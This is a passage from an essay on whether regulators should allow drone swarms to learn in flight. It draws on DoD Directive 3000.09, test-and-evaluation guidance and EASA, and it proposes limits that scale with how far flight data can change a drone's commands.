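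The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires developers to test a weapon again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to confirm that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. The directive restricts learning after testing but does not ban it. Taken literally, the rule would require a new test after every significant update to a weapon that learned in flight, which is impossible during a mission. The rule does not cover unarmed search swarms.

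Testers have a related problem even when developers make all the changes on the ground. The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it hard to generalise from particular tests, and recommends involving testers from the start of development and evaluating continually. A drone that learns in flight changes its configuration more often than any developer could, and does so without a tester present.

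### Should regulators exclude learning in flight?

Excluding in-flight learning keeps responsibility clear. A regulator approves a design and expects every copy to match it, but thirty drones that learn in flight become thirty different designs within seconds. If two of them collide, investigators need the exact weights of both at the moment of impact, and the recording that EASA wants for monitoring and accident investigation would have to include every update. Even a complete record might not explain why a network learned what it did.

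Much of the benefit of learning in flight may also be available without the risk. A rescue team can collect data on one flight, retrain and test the controller on the ground, and load the new version before the next flight. The swarm can't adapt to unfamiliar wind during a flight, but the team has at least some evidence that each controller is safe before it flies over people.

But a fixed controller also meets conditions that nobody tested, and it can't adapt to them. In strong wind, the conventional controller that O'Connell and colleagues tested strayed about two and a half times as far from its path as their adaptive one. The adaptive controller may therefore be safer when drones fly in neighbouring lanes. EASA notes that some uses of AI bring a demonstrable safety benefit, and Bloomfield and colleagues advise weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating.

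The scope of a ban would also be hard to define. An adaptive controller whose only basis function is the constant 1 has one weight, which follows the accumulated tracking error. This is essentially the integral term in a conventional autopilot, which engineers have used for decades and no regulator would call dangerous learning. Neural-Fly adapts 12 weights in much the same way, while Pan and colleagues retrain a whole policy. A sensible rule would depend on how far flight data can change a drone's commands, and should treat retraining a policy much more strictly than adjusting an integral term.

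Excluding a whole policy that retrains in a swarm above people is right for now, because no one has shown that a drone closely surrounded by others always has a safe command or that a backup will survive the event that triggers it. The argument for exclusion is weaker when the drone learns only a small correction with a clipped output and keeps to its own corridor. An authority could allow that first over unpopulated ground, with the weights logged throughout and reset before each flight. Those flights could count towards the thousands of flights needed for the error interval.
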